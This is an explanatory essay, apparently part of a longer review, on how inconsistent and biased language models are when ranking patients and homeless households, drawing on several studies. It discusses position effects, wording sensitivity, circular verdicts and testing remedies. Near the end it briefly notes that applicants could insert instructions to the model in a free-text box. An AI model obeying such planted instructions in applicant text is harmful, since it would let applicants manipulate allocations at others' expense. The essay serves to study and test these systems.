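The model favoured patients with less wealth and fewer connections. Hospitals have often done the reverse, and a model trained on human writing might have copied them. The result also differs from Omar and colleagues' finding that models recommended more scans for patients with high incomes, although those models judged each patient separately.

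### Position and repeatability

The model chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of comparisons, ranging from 61.2% to 87.4% across scenarios. The order was random, so patients listed first had no systematic advantage in their descriptions.

Gandhi and Balas showed each pair in only one order, so they couldn't count how often a swap would change the verdict. But the first-listed patient's 76.6% win rate implies a minimum. At that rate, showing 100 pairs in both orders would produce 200 answers, and the first-listed patient would win 153 of them. If the same patient won both times in every pair, the first position would win only 100 times, once per pair. The extra 53 wins can only come from pairs in which whoever is listed first wins. Swapping the patients would therefore change the verdict in at least 53% of pairs. The minimum is 22% in the scenario with the weakest position effect and 75%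 in the one with the strongest.

The model looked much more consistent when the researchers repeated the same text. They sent one pair from each scenario 30 times, and 92.9% of the answers matched the most common choice for that pair. The choice never changed in four scenarios, and between 76.7% and 90.0% of answers matched in the other three. The measure used for other chatbots is how often two answers to the same text differ, which would be about 12% of the time on average here and 37% in the least stable scenario.

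These repeats covered only seven pairs, so 12% is a rough estimate. Still, a tester who only repeated the same questions would have concluded the model was fairly reliable, even though its choice often depended on which patient was listed first.

The priority scores also look more reliable than they are. They typically varied by about a fifth of their average when the same text was repeated. For a patient who averaged 80 points, that is about 17 points, as large as the average advantage of an Indigenous patient over a White one. Yet the model chose the patient with the higher score in 95.1% of comparisons, which makes its choices look carefully reasoned. Gandhi and Balas warn that clinicians might mistake such scores for objective measures of urgency.

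### What an odds ratio of 16 means

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds with the characteristic}}{\text{odds without it}}$$

Starting from an even chance, an odds ratio of 16.48 would raise the odds of the model choosing an Indigenous patient from 1:1 to 16.48:1. The probability would rise from 50% to 94%, so the model would not be 16 times as likely to choose that patient. The researchers nevertheless report 80.7% (the 50% starting point plus 30.7 percentage points).

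The position effect explains most of the difference. Suppose the model picks the first of two patients with the same description 12 times out of 13 (92%), which is roughly what the published figures imply. If an Indigenous patient is listed first and an otherwise identical White patient second, the odds of the model choosing the Indigenous patient are 12 × 16.48, or about 198 to 1, which is 99.5% of the time. If they swap places, the odds of it choosing the White patient are 12 ÷ 16.48, or 0.73 to 1, so it chooses the Indigenous patient 58% of the time. The average is 79%, close to the reported figure. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that a characteristic has the same effect in both positions, which was not true for 13 of the 17 characteristics.

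The position effect is larger in this example (92%) than in the full test (76.6%) because the two patients are alike in every other way. Pairs in the full test differed in about five of the eight characteristics on average, which often gave the model a preference too strong for the order to reverse, as Huang's formula for moral dilemmas would predict.

### Breaking a tie or hiding a preference

Picking the first option is fairly harmless if a model has no preference, since something has to break the tie. It is worse if the order makes the model choose an option it would otherwise rank lower. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these two cases, using job applications and paint colours for a child's room.

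The researchers first asked a model to choose at temperature 0, with the options in both orders. If the model chose the same position each time, they repeated the question many times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. A model with no preference should choose each option about half the time. If the model chose one option significantly more often, it had a preference that the position effect had hidden.

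Suppose a model scores blue at 5.0 and green at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, it chooses blue when blue is first (5.2 against 5.1) and green when green is first (5.3 against 5.0). It chooses each colour half the time, so it appears to have no preference. With some randomness added to the scores, it chooses green more often overall. In three older models, eight of the 12 pairs of colours involved a hidden preference of this kind.

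Asking once in each order and averaging the answers would therefore have missed most of these preferences at temperature zero. Letting the models say the options were tied didn't remove the position effect either. The models tended to pick the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones, so a hospital that measured the effect on one group of patients couldn't assume it would be the same for another.

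In Yin and colleagues' test, position mattered far more than gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of pairs with a man and a woman, almost the same as in pairs of the same gender (93.6%). In Gandhi and Balas's test, by contrast, race and status sometimes outweighed order. Position partly cancelled these preferences, which had no clinical basis, but that doesn't make the result fair to either patient.

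### A forced choice between equals

Gandhi and Balas point out that their design probably exaggerates the effects. The two patients in every comparison had equal medical need, so race, status or position could determine the choice without having to outweigh a medical difference. The model also had no option to express uncertainty, pass the decision to a doctor or recommend drawing lots.

Drawing lots would have been a respectable answer. *Lottery or Triage?* describes an influential article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random allocation among patients with similar prognoses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Models given the option of choosing at random between kidney patients usually took it in Hosseini and colleagues' study but hardly ever in Dickerson and colleagues', so it is hard to guess how often this GPT-5 model would have drawn lots.

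The findings also come from one model on one day. The researchers requested it under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. The profiles were invented and much tidier than real medical records. The analysis estimated the effect of each characteristic separately, so it doesn't show whether, for example, a high-status job counts against Black and White patients equally.

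### Could the preferences be justified?

Some ethical views would support part of what the model did. Prioritarians give extra weight to helping people who are worse off, which could justify some priority for patients from groups that have long had worse access to care. Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022), in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, examine whether the arguments for affirmative action in education and employment also apply to scarce vaccines and ventilators. According to *The role of social justice in triage revisited*, the Council of Europe's 2023 recommendations on medical shortages call for both non-discrimination and attention to systematically disadvantaged groups.

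Some people also defend giving 90-year-olds lower priority. On the "fair innings" view, people who have had less chance to live through the stages of life have a stronger claim. Others think age should count only when it affects a patient's prognosis, and the instructions here had ruled that out.

The penalties for status are harder to defend. To avoid favouring the friends of hospital leaders, the model only needed to ignore the friendship, but it put those friends behind strangers. A high-status job could be relevant in one scenario, financial support from the hospital's foundation, because the instructions equalised patients' clinical need but not their finances. The penalty was largest there, with an odds ratio of 0.014, but it appeared in all seven scenarios, including the specialist appointment, where it is hard to see why a banker should wait longer than a shop worker.

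The model's choices don't fit a simple rule of helping the worst off either. It preferred hourly or service workers to the unemployed. It also penalised surgeons less than chief executives, with odds ratios relative to hourly or service workers of 0.095 for surgeons and 0.043 for chief executives.

Even someone who agreed with all of these preferences could reasonably object to how the model applied them. *Who decides who goes first?* describes a widely used standard from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires limits on care to be based on public reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* explains that making the reasons public lets people object and suggest alternatives, and that similar cases should be treated similarly.

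A hospital that wanted to give Indigenous patients priority could announce the policy, decide how much weight to give it and answer objections. Nobody set the weight the model used, and it changed from one service to another. The odds ratio for Black patients, for example, was 5.8 for the specialist appointment and 14.2 for mental health care. In the worked example, an Indigenous patient's chance also fell from 99.5% to 58% when the two patients swapped places, which supporters of the priority should object to as much as opponents.

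### One detail, before or after the first answer

The timing of a social detail can also affect the verdict. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this in spring 2026 with GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The two patients differed slightly in expected benefit. In one version, treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and 82.5% for Person B. If it succeeded, either would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years (one equals a year in full health). On average, treating Person A would produce 17 such years and treating Person B 16.5.

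The models were told to focus on relevant clinical considerations. They gave each person a probability, and the person with the higher probability counted as the recommendation. In the low-stakes version, both people would get treatment and the model only decided who went first. In the high-stakes version, only one treatment slot was left.

The researchers then asked the question again with one contrast added, such as "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." They measured the shift towards Person B as

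$$\Delta = p_B^{(2)} - p_B^{(1)}$$

where $p_B^{(1)}$ is the probability for Person B before the new detail and $p_B^{(2)}$ is the probability after it. If it rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the shift is 0.10 and the recommendation flips to Person B. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the shift is twice as large but the recommendation stays the same.

In one set-up, the second question continued the same conversation, so the model could see its first answer. In the other, the model received the case and the new detail in a fresh conversation. Eight details, including low income, minority background, age and sex, were tested on four models, giving 32 comparisons between the set-ups. The shift differed significantly in 16 of them, while chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the shift was more favourable to Person B when the earlier answer was visible, and in the other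 five it was more favourable in the fresh conversation.

The difference was clearest for GPT-5-mini. Adding that Person B was a caregiver raised the share of recommendations for Person B by 81 percentage points when the first answer was visible, but by only 2.5 points in a fresh conversation.

The comparison may not be perfectly matched, because the researchers describe running the fresh conversations only with the small medical difference and low stakes, while the 81-point figure seems to include harder conditions too. GPT-5-mini moved less in the harder conditions, so a matched test would probably show an even larger difference for it. For DeepSeek, which often moved more in fresh conversations, the mismatch could explain part of the result.

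The facts are the same in both set-ups, so it is inconsistent for the model to give caregiving very different weight depending on when it learns about it. One could argue that a caregiver should go first when both patients will get treatment anyway, but that argument would apply equally when the model learns about the caregiving at the start.

### Why the earlier answer matters

Gibson and colleagues suggest that models treat the addition of a detail as evidence that it matters. If someone repeats a question to you and adds that one patient is a caregiver, you may reasonably assume they think this should affect your answer. Hospital software can create the same situation unintentionally. If a program resends a patient's record to the model whenever someone fills in a missing field, the model may treat a routine update as a sign that the new information should affect its answer.

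To check whether the models changed their answers simply because they were asked again, the researchers repeated the original case word for word, added a sentence saying that there was no new clinical information, or stated whether each patient's case number was odd or even. None of these significantly shifted any model's answers in either set-up.

These controls also limit the proposed explanation. If supplying a detail were enough to make it matter, the case numbers should have had some effect, since they were new details too. Telling the models that one patient was male and the other female made no meaningful difference either. It seems more likely that a late detail strengthens a preference the model already has, such as one for caregivers or people with low incomes. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling the model that software had added the detail automatically and checking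 whether the shift became smaller.

The results with stronger wording partly support this explanation. When "lower-income background" became "disadvantaged background", the share of runs in which GPT-5-mini switched to Person B rose from 68% to 94%. Calling a minority background "marginalized" raised the share from 61% to 92%, and all four models shifted further towards Person B. The researchers think such words convey which answer the user wants. However, "marginalized" also adds information, because not every member of a minority is marginalised, so some of the change may be a response to a different description. Adding "with significant family responsibilities" made no notable difference for caregivers.

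The researchers also tried giving the favourable detail to Person A instead, to check that the models weren't simply shifting towards the second patient or the one with the lower chance of success. GPT-5-mini then shifted towards Person A in all 32 conditions. The other models did so in fewer, from 13 for GPT-5.2 to 23 for Kimi K2.5.

Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it, as often happened with DeepSeek. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, usually with advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. But the models in the study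 also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. These two tendencies could have opposite effects, which might explain why seeing the earlier answer made DeepSeek more consistent and GPT-5-mini less consistent. Nobody has tested that explanation on choices between patients.

### Flips in near-ties

The social details had less effect as the medical difference grew. Gibson and colleagues lowered Person B's chance of success to 78.75%, which widened the gap from 0.5 to 1.25 quality-adjusted life years. The models then generally shifted less and flipped less often. In preliminary tests with a gap of 5 years, they did not shift meaningfully. Raising the stakes had a smaller and less regular effect.

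Most of the earlier comparisons show the same pattern. People almost never changed their minds about who should get a kidney when the choice was obvious, and a friend's misleading opinion swayed ChatGPT Health's answers mainly in borderline cases.

When two patients are nearly tied, a change in the model's choice does limited medical harm. In the closest version, choosing Person B over Person A loses half a quality-adjusted life year on average, out of 17. But near-ties are common in allocation, because when many people compete for one place, the top candidates are often almost equal. If a model always favours whoever is listed first or has children in these cases, the same kinds of people will repeatedly lose out.

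If a model gives enough weight to caregiving, this can offset a real medical advantage and leave the model evenly split on a medically clear case. DeepSeek came closest to this, since caregiving and low income strongly affected its choices at both 0.5 and 1.25 years. Conversely, the patients in Gandhi and Balas's study were medically equal, but many of the pairs can't have been near-ties for the model, given how much weight it put on race and status.

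Some newer models may be less affected by details added late. Gibson and colleagues ran small additional tests with the caregiver and low-income details, under the conditions most likely to produce a shift. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't shift, and GPT-5.4 mini shifted only slightly, in response to the caregiver detail. The researchers treat these tests as exploratory because they covered only two of the eight details and one combination of stakes and medical difference.

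## Ranking homeless households and emergency patients

A housing office may have hundreds of households waiting for a few places, and an emergency department has to decide the order in which to see its patients. Asking a chatbot to rank a long list all at once tends to give unreliable results, because the ranking depends on the length of the list and the order of the names. Researchers usually show the chatbot two cases at a time, ask which should come first, and combine the answers into a single ranking.

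*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) used this method to sort patients' messages to their doctors. An inbox of 30 messages contains 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). The researchers had each model compare every pair, then sorted the messages by a score based mainly on how many comparisons each one won. Sorting 30 items normally takes far fewer comparisons, because once a computer knows that A comes before B and B before C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. That shortcut is risky when the model doing the comparing makes mistakes, because the final order can depend on how the messages were arranged at the start.

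Models make more mistakes when two cases are close. On real messages from an American hospital, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the more urgent message in 88% of pairs that were at least four levels apart on a six-level scale, 72% of pairs two or three levels apart, and 60% of closer pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Training the model on examples of more and less urgent messages raised its accuracy on the closer pairs only to 64%.

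### Circular verdicts

If a judge puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three verdicts form a circular triad. Any ranking of A, B and C will contradict at least one of these verdicts, whatever method produces it.

The coefficient of consistency, written $\zeta$ (zeta), measures how many circular triads a judge produces. Suppose the judge has compared every pair among $n$ cases, and case $i$ has won $s_i$ of its comparisons. The number of circular triads is

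$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term is the number of ways to pick three cases, $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$. In any three cases that don't form a circle, exactly one case beats the other two. The second term counts these, using $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ for each case, and what remains must be circles. The largest possible number of circles is

$$T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

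and the coefficient compares the two:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

It is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

In an example with four patients, D beats the other three, while A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. D has three wins and the others have one each. There are four ways to pick three patients, and the second term is 3 (all from D's wins), so $T$ is 4 − 3, or 1. The maximum for four patients is 4 × (16 − 4)/24, or 2, so zeta is 0.5.

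A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. With 30 cases, this would give about 1,015 circles, compared with a maximum of 1,120, and a zeta of about 0.09. With several hundred cases, zeta would be close to zero. For long lists, the share of circular groups is therefore about $(1-\zeta)/4$, so a zeta of 0.8 means that about 5% are circular.

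*Can LLMs Rank?*, in which Pokharel and colleagues apply zeta to rankings made by language models, misprints the formula for this share. Equation 4 divides the number of circles by the number of pairs, $\binom{n}{2}$, but the rate they describe is per group of three, so the denominator should be $\binom{n}{3}$. For the four patients, the correct rate is 1/4. The printed formula gives 1/6, which would raise zeta from 0.5 to 0.67.

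### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same cases agree. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same case first and discordant if they don't. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. A tau of 0.9 means the two rankings put 95% of pairs in the same order and 5% in opposite orders.

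In the four-patient example, A, B and C each have one win, so an office that ranks by wins must break the tie. Using the same verdicts, one office might rank the patients D, A, B, C and another D, B, C, A. These rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, which gives a tau of 0.33.

A judge can answer without circles in every run and still produce a different order each time. For example, a judge that shuffles the names before each run and then answers every question according to the shuffled order would always have a zeta of 1, but its rankings from different runs would have an average tau of zero.

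The reverse is also possible. If a judge gives the same verdicts about the four patients every time, including the circle, and the office always breaks ties alphabetically, then tau is 1 even though zeta is 0.5. Patient C always ranks behind A, although the judge put C ahead of A every time, and repeating the questions would never reveal the problem.

### Housing in St. Louis and emergency care in Boston

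In June 2026, Pokharel and colleagues used both measures to test three models on real records. The housing records came from St. Louis and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help with homelessness between 2021 and 2024. The emergency records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised patient records from a Boston hospital.

For housing, the models had to predict which of two households was more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. For emergency care, they had to choose which patient to see first, based on vital signs, main complaint, medications and similar details. The prompt explained the Emergency Severity Index, the five-level scale that triage nurses use.

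The researchers first took 30 cases from each of the four groups and had each model judge all 435 pairs within each group. They then moved on to all the households and 500 emergency patients. Comparing every pair of households would have taken 243,253 questions, so they drew 40% of the pairs at random. They turned the verdicts into a ranking with a method called Rank Centrality, which gives a household more credit for beating others that rank highly. They then repeated the whole process with a new random draw.

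The table shows the results for three of the groups. Zeta is the average of the two runs, and tau compares their rankings.

| Group | Llama: zeta | Llama: tau | DeepSeek: zeta | DeepSeek: tau | Qwen: zeta | Qwen: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

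No model was best on both measures. Llama had the highest zeta in every group, including the single adults, and Qwen always had the highest tau. The choice of model would therefore have depended on whether someone checked only for circles (zeta) or only whether the ranking stayed the same (tau).

The difference in tau is convincing only for families. Among young people and emergency patients, Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.002, and each tau comes from a single pair of runs. Llama's lead in zeta was larger, and Llama's two runs gave nearly the same zeta within each group.

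All three models were far more consistent than coin tosses, with circles in about 2 to 5% of groups of three, compared with 25% for coin tosses. But on a list as long as that of the 500 emergency patients, a tau of about 0.9 still means that the two runs put roughly 6,500 pairs of patients in opposite orders.

Many of those reversals may have been harmless. Of the 30 emergency patients in the first stage, 17 were at level 3 on the nurses' scale and ten were at level 2. The two patients were at the same level in 182 of the 435 comparisons, so the nurses' scale did not rank either above the other. Zeta gives a circle among three patients at the same level the same weight as one that puts a patient with a minor complaint ahead of someone in cardiac arrest.

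Tau also depends on which pairs each run compared, not just on changes in the model's judgment. The two runs drew different pairs, so only about 16% of all possible pairs came up in both (0.4 × 0.4). Even a model that always gave the same verdict on the same pair could produce two different rankings if some of its verdicts were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). More comparisons per household reduce this problem. With 40% of pairs, each household in the full list was compared with about 279 others, but a household in a list of 30 would be compared with only about 12. As expected, rankings of the longer lists were more stable.

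The researchers suggest using zeta to tell these causes apart. If zeta is high and tau is low, the verdicts are consistent with each other but too few, and collecting more should help. If zeta is low, the verdicts conflict.

The data also can't support the researchers' conclusion that the language models' errors don't depend on the distance between two cases in the way a standard mathematical model assumes. In that model, neighbours in the ranking are always the same distance apart, and the share of circular groups falls towards zero as the list grows. In the researchers' data, the share stayed about the same. But they made their shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full ones, and a random draw has, on average, the same share of circular groups as the full list, whatever the judge is like. A small random sample can therefore give a fair estimate of zeta for the whole list.

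The way the researchers obtained the verdicts probably affected the scores too. They revised the prompts to make the models more consistent and found that asking for a short explanation helped. Sometimes the stated decision contradicted the explanation, as it did in some of the moral dilemmas, so they had another model read each answer and extract the final choice. The prompts also let the models declare a tie, although the formula for zeta requires a winner in every pair.

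### Larger models

All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Pokharel and colleagues chose models they could run on their own computers because the records were confidential. These models' scores therefore don't describe leading chatbots.

Evidence on larger models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that circular preferences became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of groups of three in the largest. It asked which of two states of the world a model would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot, and combined answers from repeated questions, with the options in both orders, before looking for circles. This removes much of the noise and position effect that an office would face if it asked each question once. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two written answers was better and found circular preference rates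 of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Neither test involved patients or households, and the two papers' rates aren't directly comparable.

Random noise doesn't explain all of the circles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven openly downloadable models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of radioactive atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They kept the wording and order fixed and found that one ranking plus random noise could not have produced any model's answers on any topic. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

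Their explanation is that a model may switch between several rankings, none of them circular. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, each two thirds of the time. Majority votes can form the same kind of circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

If this is right, asking each question many times and taking the majority answer could make a circle more likely. In the example, if the model picks one of its rankings afresh for each question, asking about each pair once produces a circle a third of the time. With enough repeats, the majority answers would almost always form a circle.

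Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. They suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training text. This can't be the full explanation, because the models also failed the test on city populations and half-lives, which don't involve values. The analysis selected a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, even though that model's answers had also failed the test.

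### The same households with an earlier prompt

A year earlier, the St. Louis rankings were much less stable. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) ranked the same three groups of households with Llama 3 8B and an older DeepSeek model. They also drew 40% of the pairs and ran everything twice. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

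| Group | Llama, two runs | DeepSeek, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

In the 2026 study, the same Llama model's rankings of these groups had a Kendall's tau between 0.88 and 0.92. Using tau instead of Spearman's correlation can't explain the difference, since Spearman's is usually higher when two rankings broadly agree.

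The most obvious change was the prompt. The 2025 prompt told the models to assign one household to transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, and the other to an emergency shelter, using a fixed format with no explanation. The 2026 prompt asked which household was more vulnerable, defined the term, and requested a short justification. The researchers also changed how they extracted the verdicts, and the two papers don't separate the effects of these changes. Still, two housing offices that tested the same model, each with a different one of these prompts, could have reached opposite conclusions about whether its rankings were stable.

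Whether or not they were stable, the 2025 rankings correlated only weakly with the two official scoring systems that St. Louis used to set priorities, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.22. The official scores were themselves an unreliable guide to caseworkers' decisions. In pairs of single adults where only one received intensive housing support, the main official score ranked the recipient higher about 69% of the time, and Llama did so about 62% of the time. For families and young people, the models and the official scores mostly did little better than chance. Caseworkers' decisions also depend on which housing is available, so even a perfect ranking of need wouldn't predict them perfectly.

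In another experiment, the researchers showed eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of households and asked about each pair ten times. The models mostly made the same choice each time they saw a given pair, but they favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others.

The models became more consistent when the researchers removed the household details and showed only the predicted risks. Each model then followed one principle almost throughout. Seven favoured the household at lower risk, and only GPT-3.5 favoured the one at higher risk. Giving a place to the household more likely to stay housed is defensible, but it could put the most vulnerable last, and US federal policy requires homeless services to take vulnerability into account.

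### Sorting casualties after a disaster

Emergency teams often sort patients into a few categories instead of ranking them one by one. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested six models that are now old on this task. Their TRIAGE benchmark contains 87 patients from training exercises for mass-casualty incidents. Each patient has a correct category: minor injuries, treatment that can wait, immediate treatment, or little chance of survival.

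Sorting patients' messages into levels of urgency doesn't determine who comes first within each level, which is one reason Gatto and colleagues prefer to compare messages in pairs. But comparing pairs doesn't always give a better order. The researchers scored rankings of the real hospital inbox higher when urgent messages were nearer the top. Without extra training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 when it assigned levels of urgency and 0.42 when it compared pairs.

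Kirch and colleagues described the four categories in three ways and tested each description under five conditions. In one, they gave the model no additional instruction. In two others, they told it to follow either utilitarian or duty-based principles, and in the last two, they told it to act as either a cost-cutting healthcare assistant or a profit-driven doctor's assistant. They kept the temperature at zero throughout.

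The instructions had large effects. The table shows the percent chance of a correct answer for a patient of typical difficulty, calculated from the regression results in the preprint *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024).

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 75 |
| Utilitarian principles | 59 | 58 |
| Duty-based principles | 64 | 71 |
| Cost-cutting assistant | 83 | 62 |
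| Profit-driven assistant | 33 | 70 |

These figures exaggerate the change in overall accuracy, because many cases were so easy or so hard that the instruction made little difference. But they show that results from a single prompt can be misleading. With no added instruction, the two models were about equally accurate, while each harmful role badly affected only one of them.

Utilitarian principles made the answers worse, which is surprising because triage aims to save as many lives as possible. This may be because the utilitarian prompt also included instructions to be kind and generous and to help as many people as possible, which could encourage a model to give patients more care than the protocol allows. The commercial models already tended to give too much care, whereas the two open models more often gave too little.

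The effect for GPT-3.5 was −1.038 on the log-odds scale, according to the preprint's table. For a patient of typical difficulty, that is a fall from 45% to 23%. The text of the published article gives a smaller effect, −0.737, but that figure belongs to a different comparison.

The three descriptions of the categories made less difference, and the original, neutral one worked best. Kirch and colleagues take this as a sign that emphasising actions or consequences impairs the models' decisions. But the neutral description also contained medical criteria that the others left out. For example, it defined immediate patients as those who need attention within 60 minutes to survive, while the description that emphasised actions said only to assist them or obtain resources. A model that did worse with the action description may have done so because it had less information about how to categorise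 patients.

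## Whether inconsistency rules out allocation by chatbot, and what testing would be needed

The case against letting a chatbot decide who receives a bed, a home or an organ starts from the old principle of justice that an institution should treat like cases alike. A hospital breaks this principle if its chatbot favours one of two equally ill patients only because that patient was listed first. Pokharel and colleagues treat consistency as part of procedural justice, or fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions. They point out that arbitrary rankings can do harm even when the usual tests show no bias against any group. A system that chose arbitrarily among Black applicants and just as arbitrarily among white applicants would pass a test that compares the two groups' average results.

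The hospital also owes a reason to the patient who isn't chosen. If the reason is that the other patient was likely to die sooner, the family can check and dispute it. In at least half of Gandhi and Balas's pairs, the true explanation would have been that the other patient was described first, which is not an acceptable reason.

Applicants could also gain by choosing their words. In Gibson and colleagues' test, changing "lower-income background" to "disadvantaged background" made GPT-5-mini switch to that patient more often. An applicant who knew this could pick the stronger word without lying. Paid advisers would soon learn which phrases work, and people who write for themselves, perhaps in a second language, would be at a disadvantage. Applicants could also insert instructions to the model in a free-text box.

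### People vary too

People are inconsistent too. When researchers ask someone twice about the same difficult pair of kidney patients, the two answers differ roughly a fifth of the time. Anyone who would reject a chatbot for changing its answers that often would also have to reject many caseworkers and nurses.

This reply depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot should be at least as consistent as whatever it would replace, which isn't always a person. The US ranks patients for donated organs by published rules that a computer applies, so a chatbot would need a flip rate of zero to match it. Homeless services rely more on caseworkers' judgment, so the standard there is lower.

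When one model replaces many people, its errors can also fall repeatedly on the same patients. Suppose doctors at three hospitals each wrongly turn away 20% of suitable patients, at random. All three would turn away only 0.8% of suitable patients (0.2³). Now suppose the hospitals share a model that always wrongly turns away the same 5%. It makes a quarter as many mistakes, but about six times as many suitable patients are turned away by all three hospitals. If the model's errors were random instead, a second application would usually succeed. Making a model more consistent can therefore leave the patients it wrongly turns away worse off.

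However, chatbots are easier to test than doctors. Gandhi and Balas put 30,618 comparisons to a model in one day, which nobody could do with a doctor. A hospital network can therefore find a shared error more easily and correct it everywhere at once, but only if someone tests for it.

### Lotteries and forms

Inconsistent answers are easier to defend when patients have nearly equal claims. A lottery may be the fairest way to choose between people with equal claims, because a fair draw gives each of them the same chance.

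A chatbot's flips aren't a fair lottery, though. If the model favours the first name on an alphabetical list, Adams has an advantage over Young in every close case. The flips also don't reliably identify near-ties, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' smaller model often flipped even where people had a strong preference. A hospital that wants to settle near-ties by lottery should define them in advance, by a margin on a stated measure, and then hold a random draw.

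Fixed forms are a good way to deal with differences in applicants' wording, because if everyone ticks the same boxes, nobody gains from writing "disadvantaged". But the office still has to put the ticked boxes into a prompt, and the wording of that prompt then applies to every applicant. A new prompt may be the main reason the St. Louis housing rankings became so much steadier with the same Llama model. Forms also don't remove position effects or preferences about status. Gandhi and Balas generated every patient description from a template, so their inputs were already about as uniform as a form could make them.

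### Majority votes

An office could ask the model the same question 11 times and take the majority answer. If the model picks A with probability $p$ each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that the majority picks A is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

The table gives the results in percent. The second and fourth columns show how often the verdict would change if the office repeated the whole procedure.

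| Chance of A in one run | Two single runs differ | Majority of 11 picks A | Two majorities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 63 | 46 |
| 70 | 42 | 92 | 14 |
| 80 | 32 | 99 | 2 |
| 90 | 18 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 |

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs works well when the model clearly favors one answer, but hardly helps when it is almost evenly split. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will match that answer about 92% of the time. If the model gives it only 55% of the time, an office would need about 200 runs per question to reach the same 92%.

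Majority voting can also increase the effect of wording. Suppose the model picks A 70% of the time with one wording and 30% with another. Single answers to the two wordings differ 58% of the time, but majority votes differ 86% of the time, because voting makes the more common answer to each wording even more common. The result looks dependable to the office because it only ever uses one wording.

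The remedy is to spread the runs over several wordings and both orders of the options. In this example the pooled share would be close to 50%, correctly showing that the model has no settled preference. Long lists require many questions, however. Five wordings in two orders, with 11 runs of each combination, take 110 questions per pair. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, so ranking it would take 47,850 questions.

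### Swapping and abstaining

The easiest check is to swap the order of the options. The office should use the swap to detect disagreement between the two answers rather than average them, because averaging can hide a preference that the position effect has masked, as Yin and colleagues found. If the two orders give different winners, the office can discard the model's verdict and pass the case to a person.

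The office can also use repeated runs to decide when the model should abstain. Suppose it accepts a verdict only if at least 10 of 11 runs agree, and sends all other cases to people. A case in which the model picks A 95% of the time would then be accepted about 90% of the time, compared with about 11% for a case in which it picks A 70% of the time.

How much work abstention saves depends on the model. With the model Gandhi and Balas tested, a hospital that abstained whenever a swap changed the winner would have had to send more than half of the pairs to a person. Abstention also doesn't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently. If GPT-4's 60 wrong answers about dental implants all named the same complication, they would have passed any rule based on agreement.

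The people who take over the difficult cases should decide before they see the model's choice, because ChatGPT's advice affected the judgment of participants in Krügel and colleagues' study even though most of them believed it hadn't.

### Published formulas

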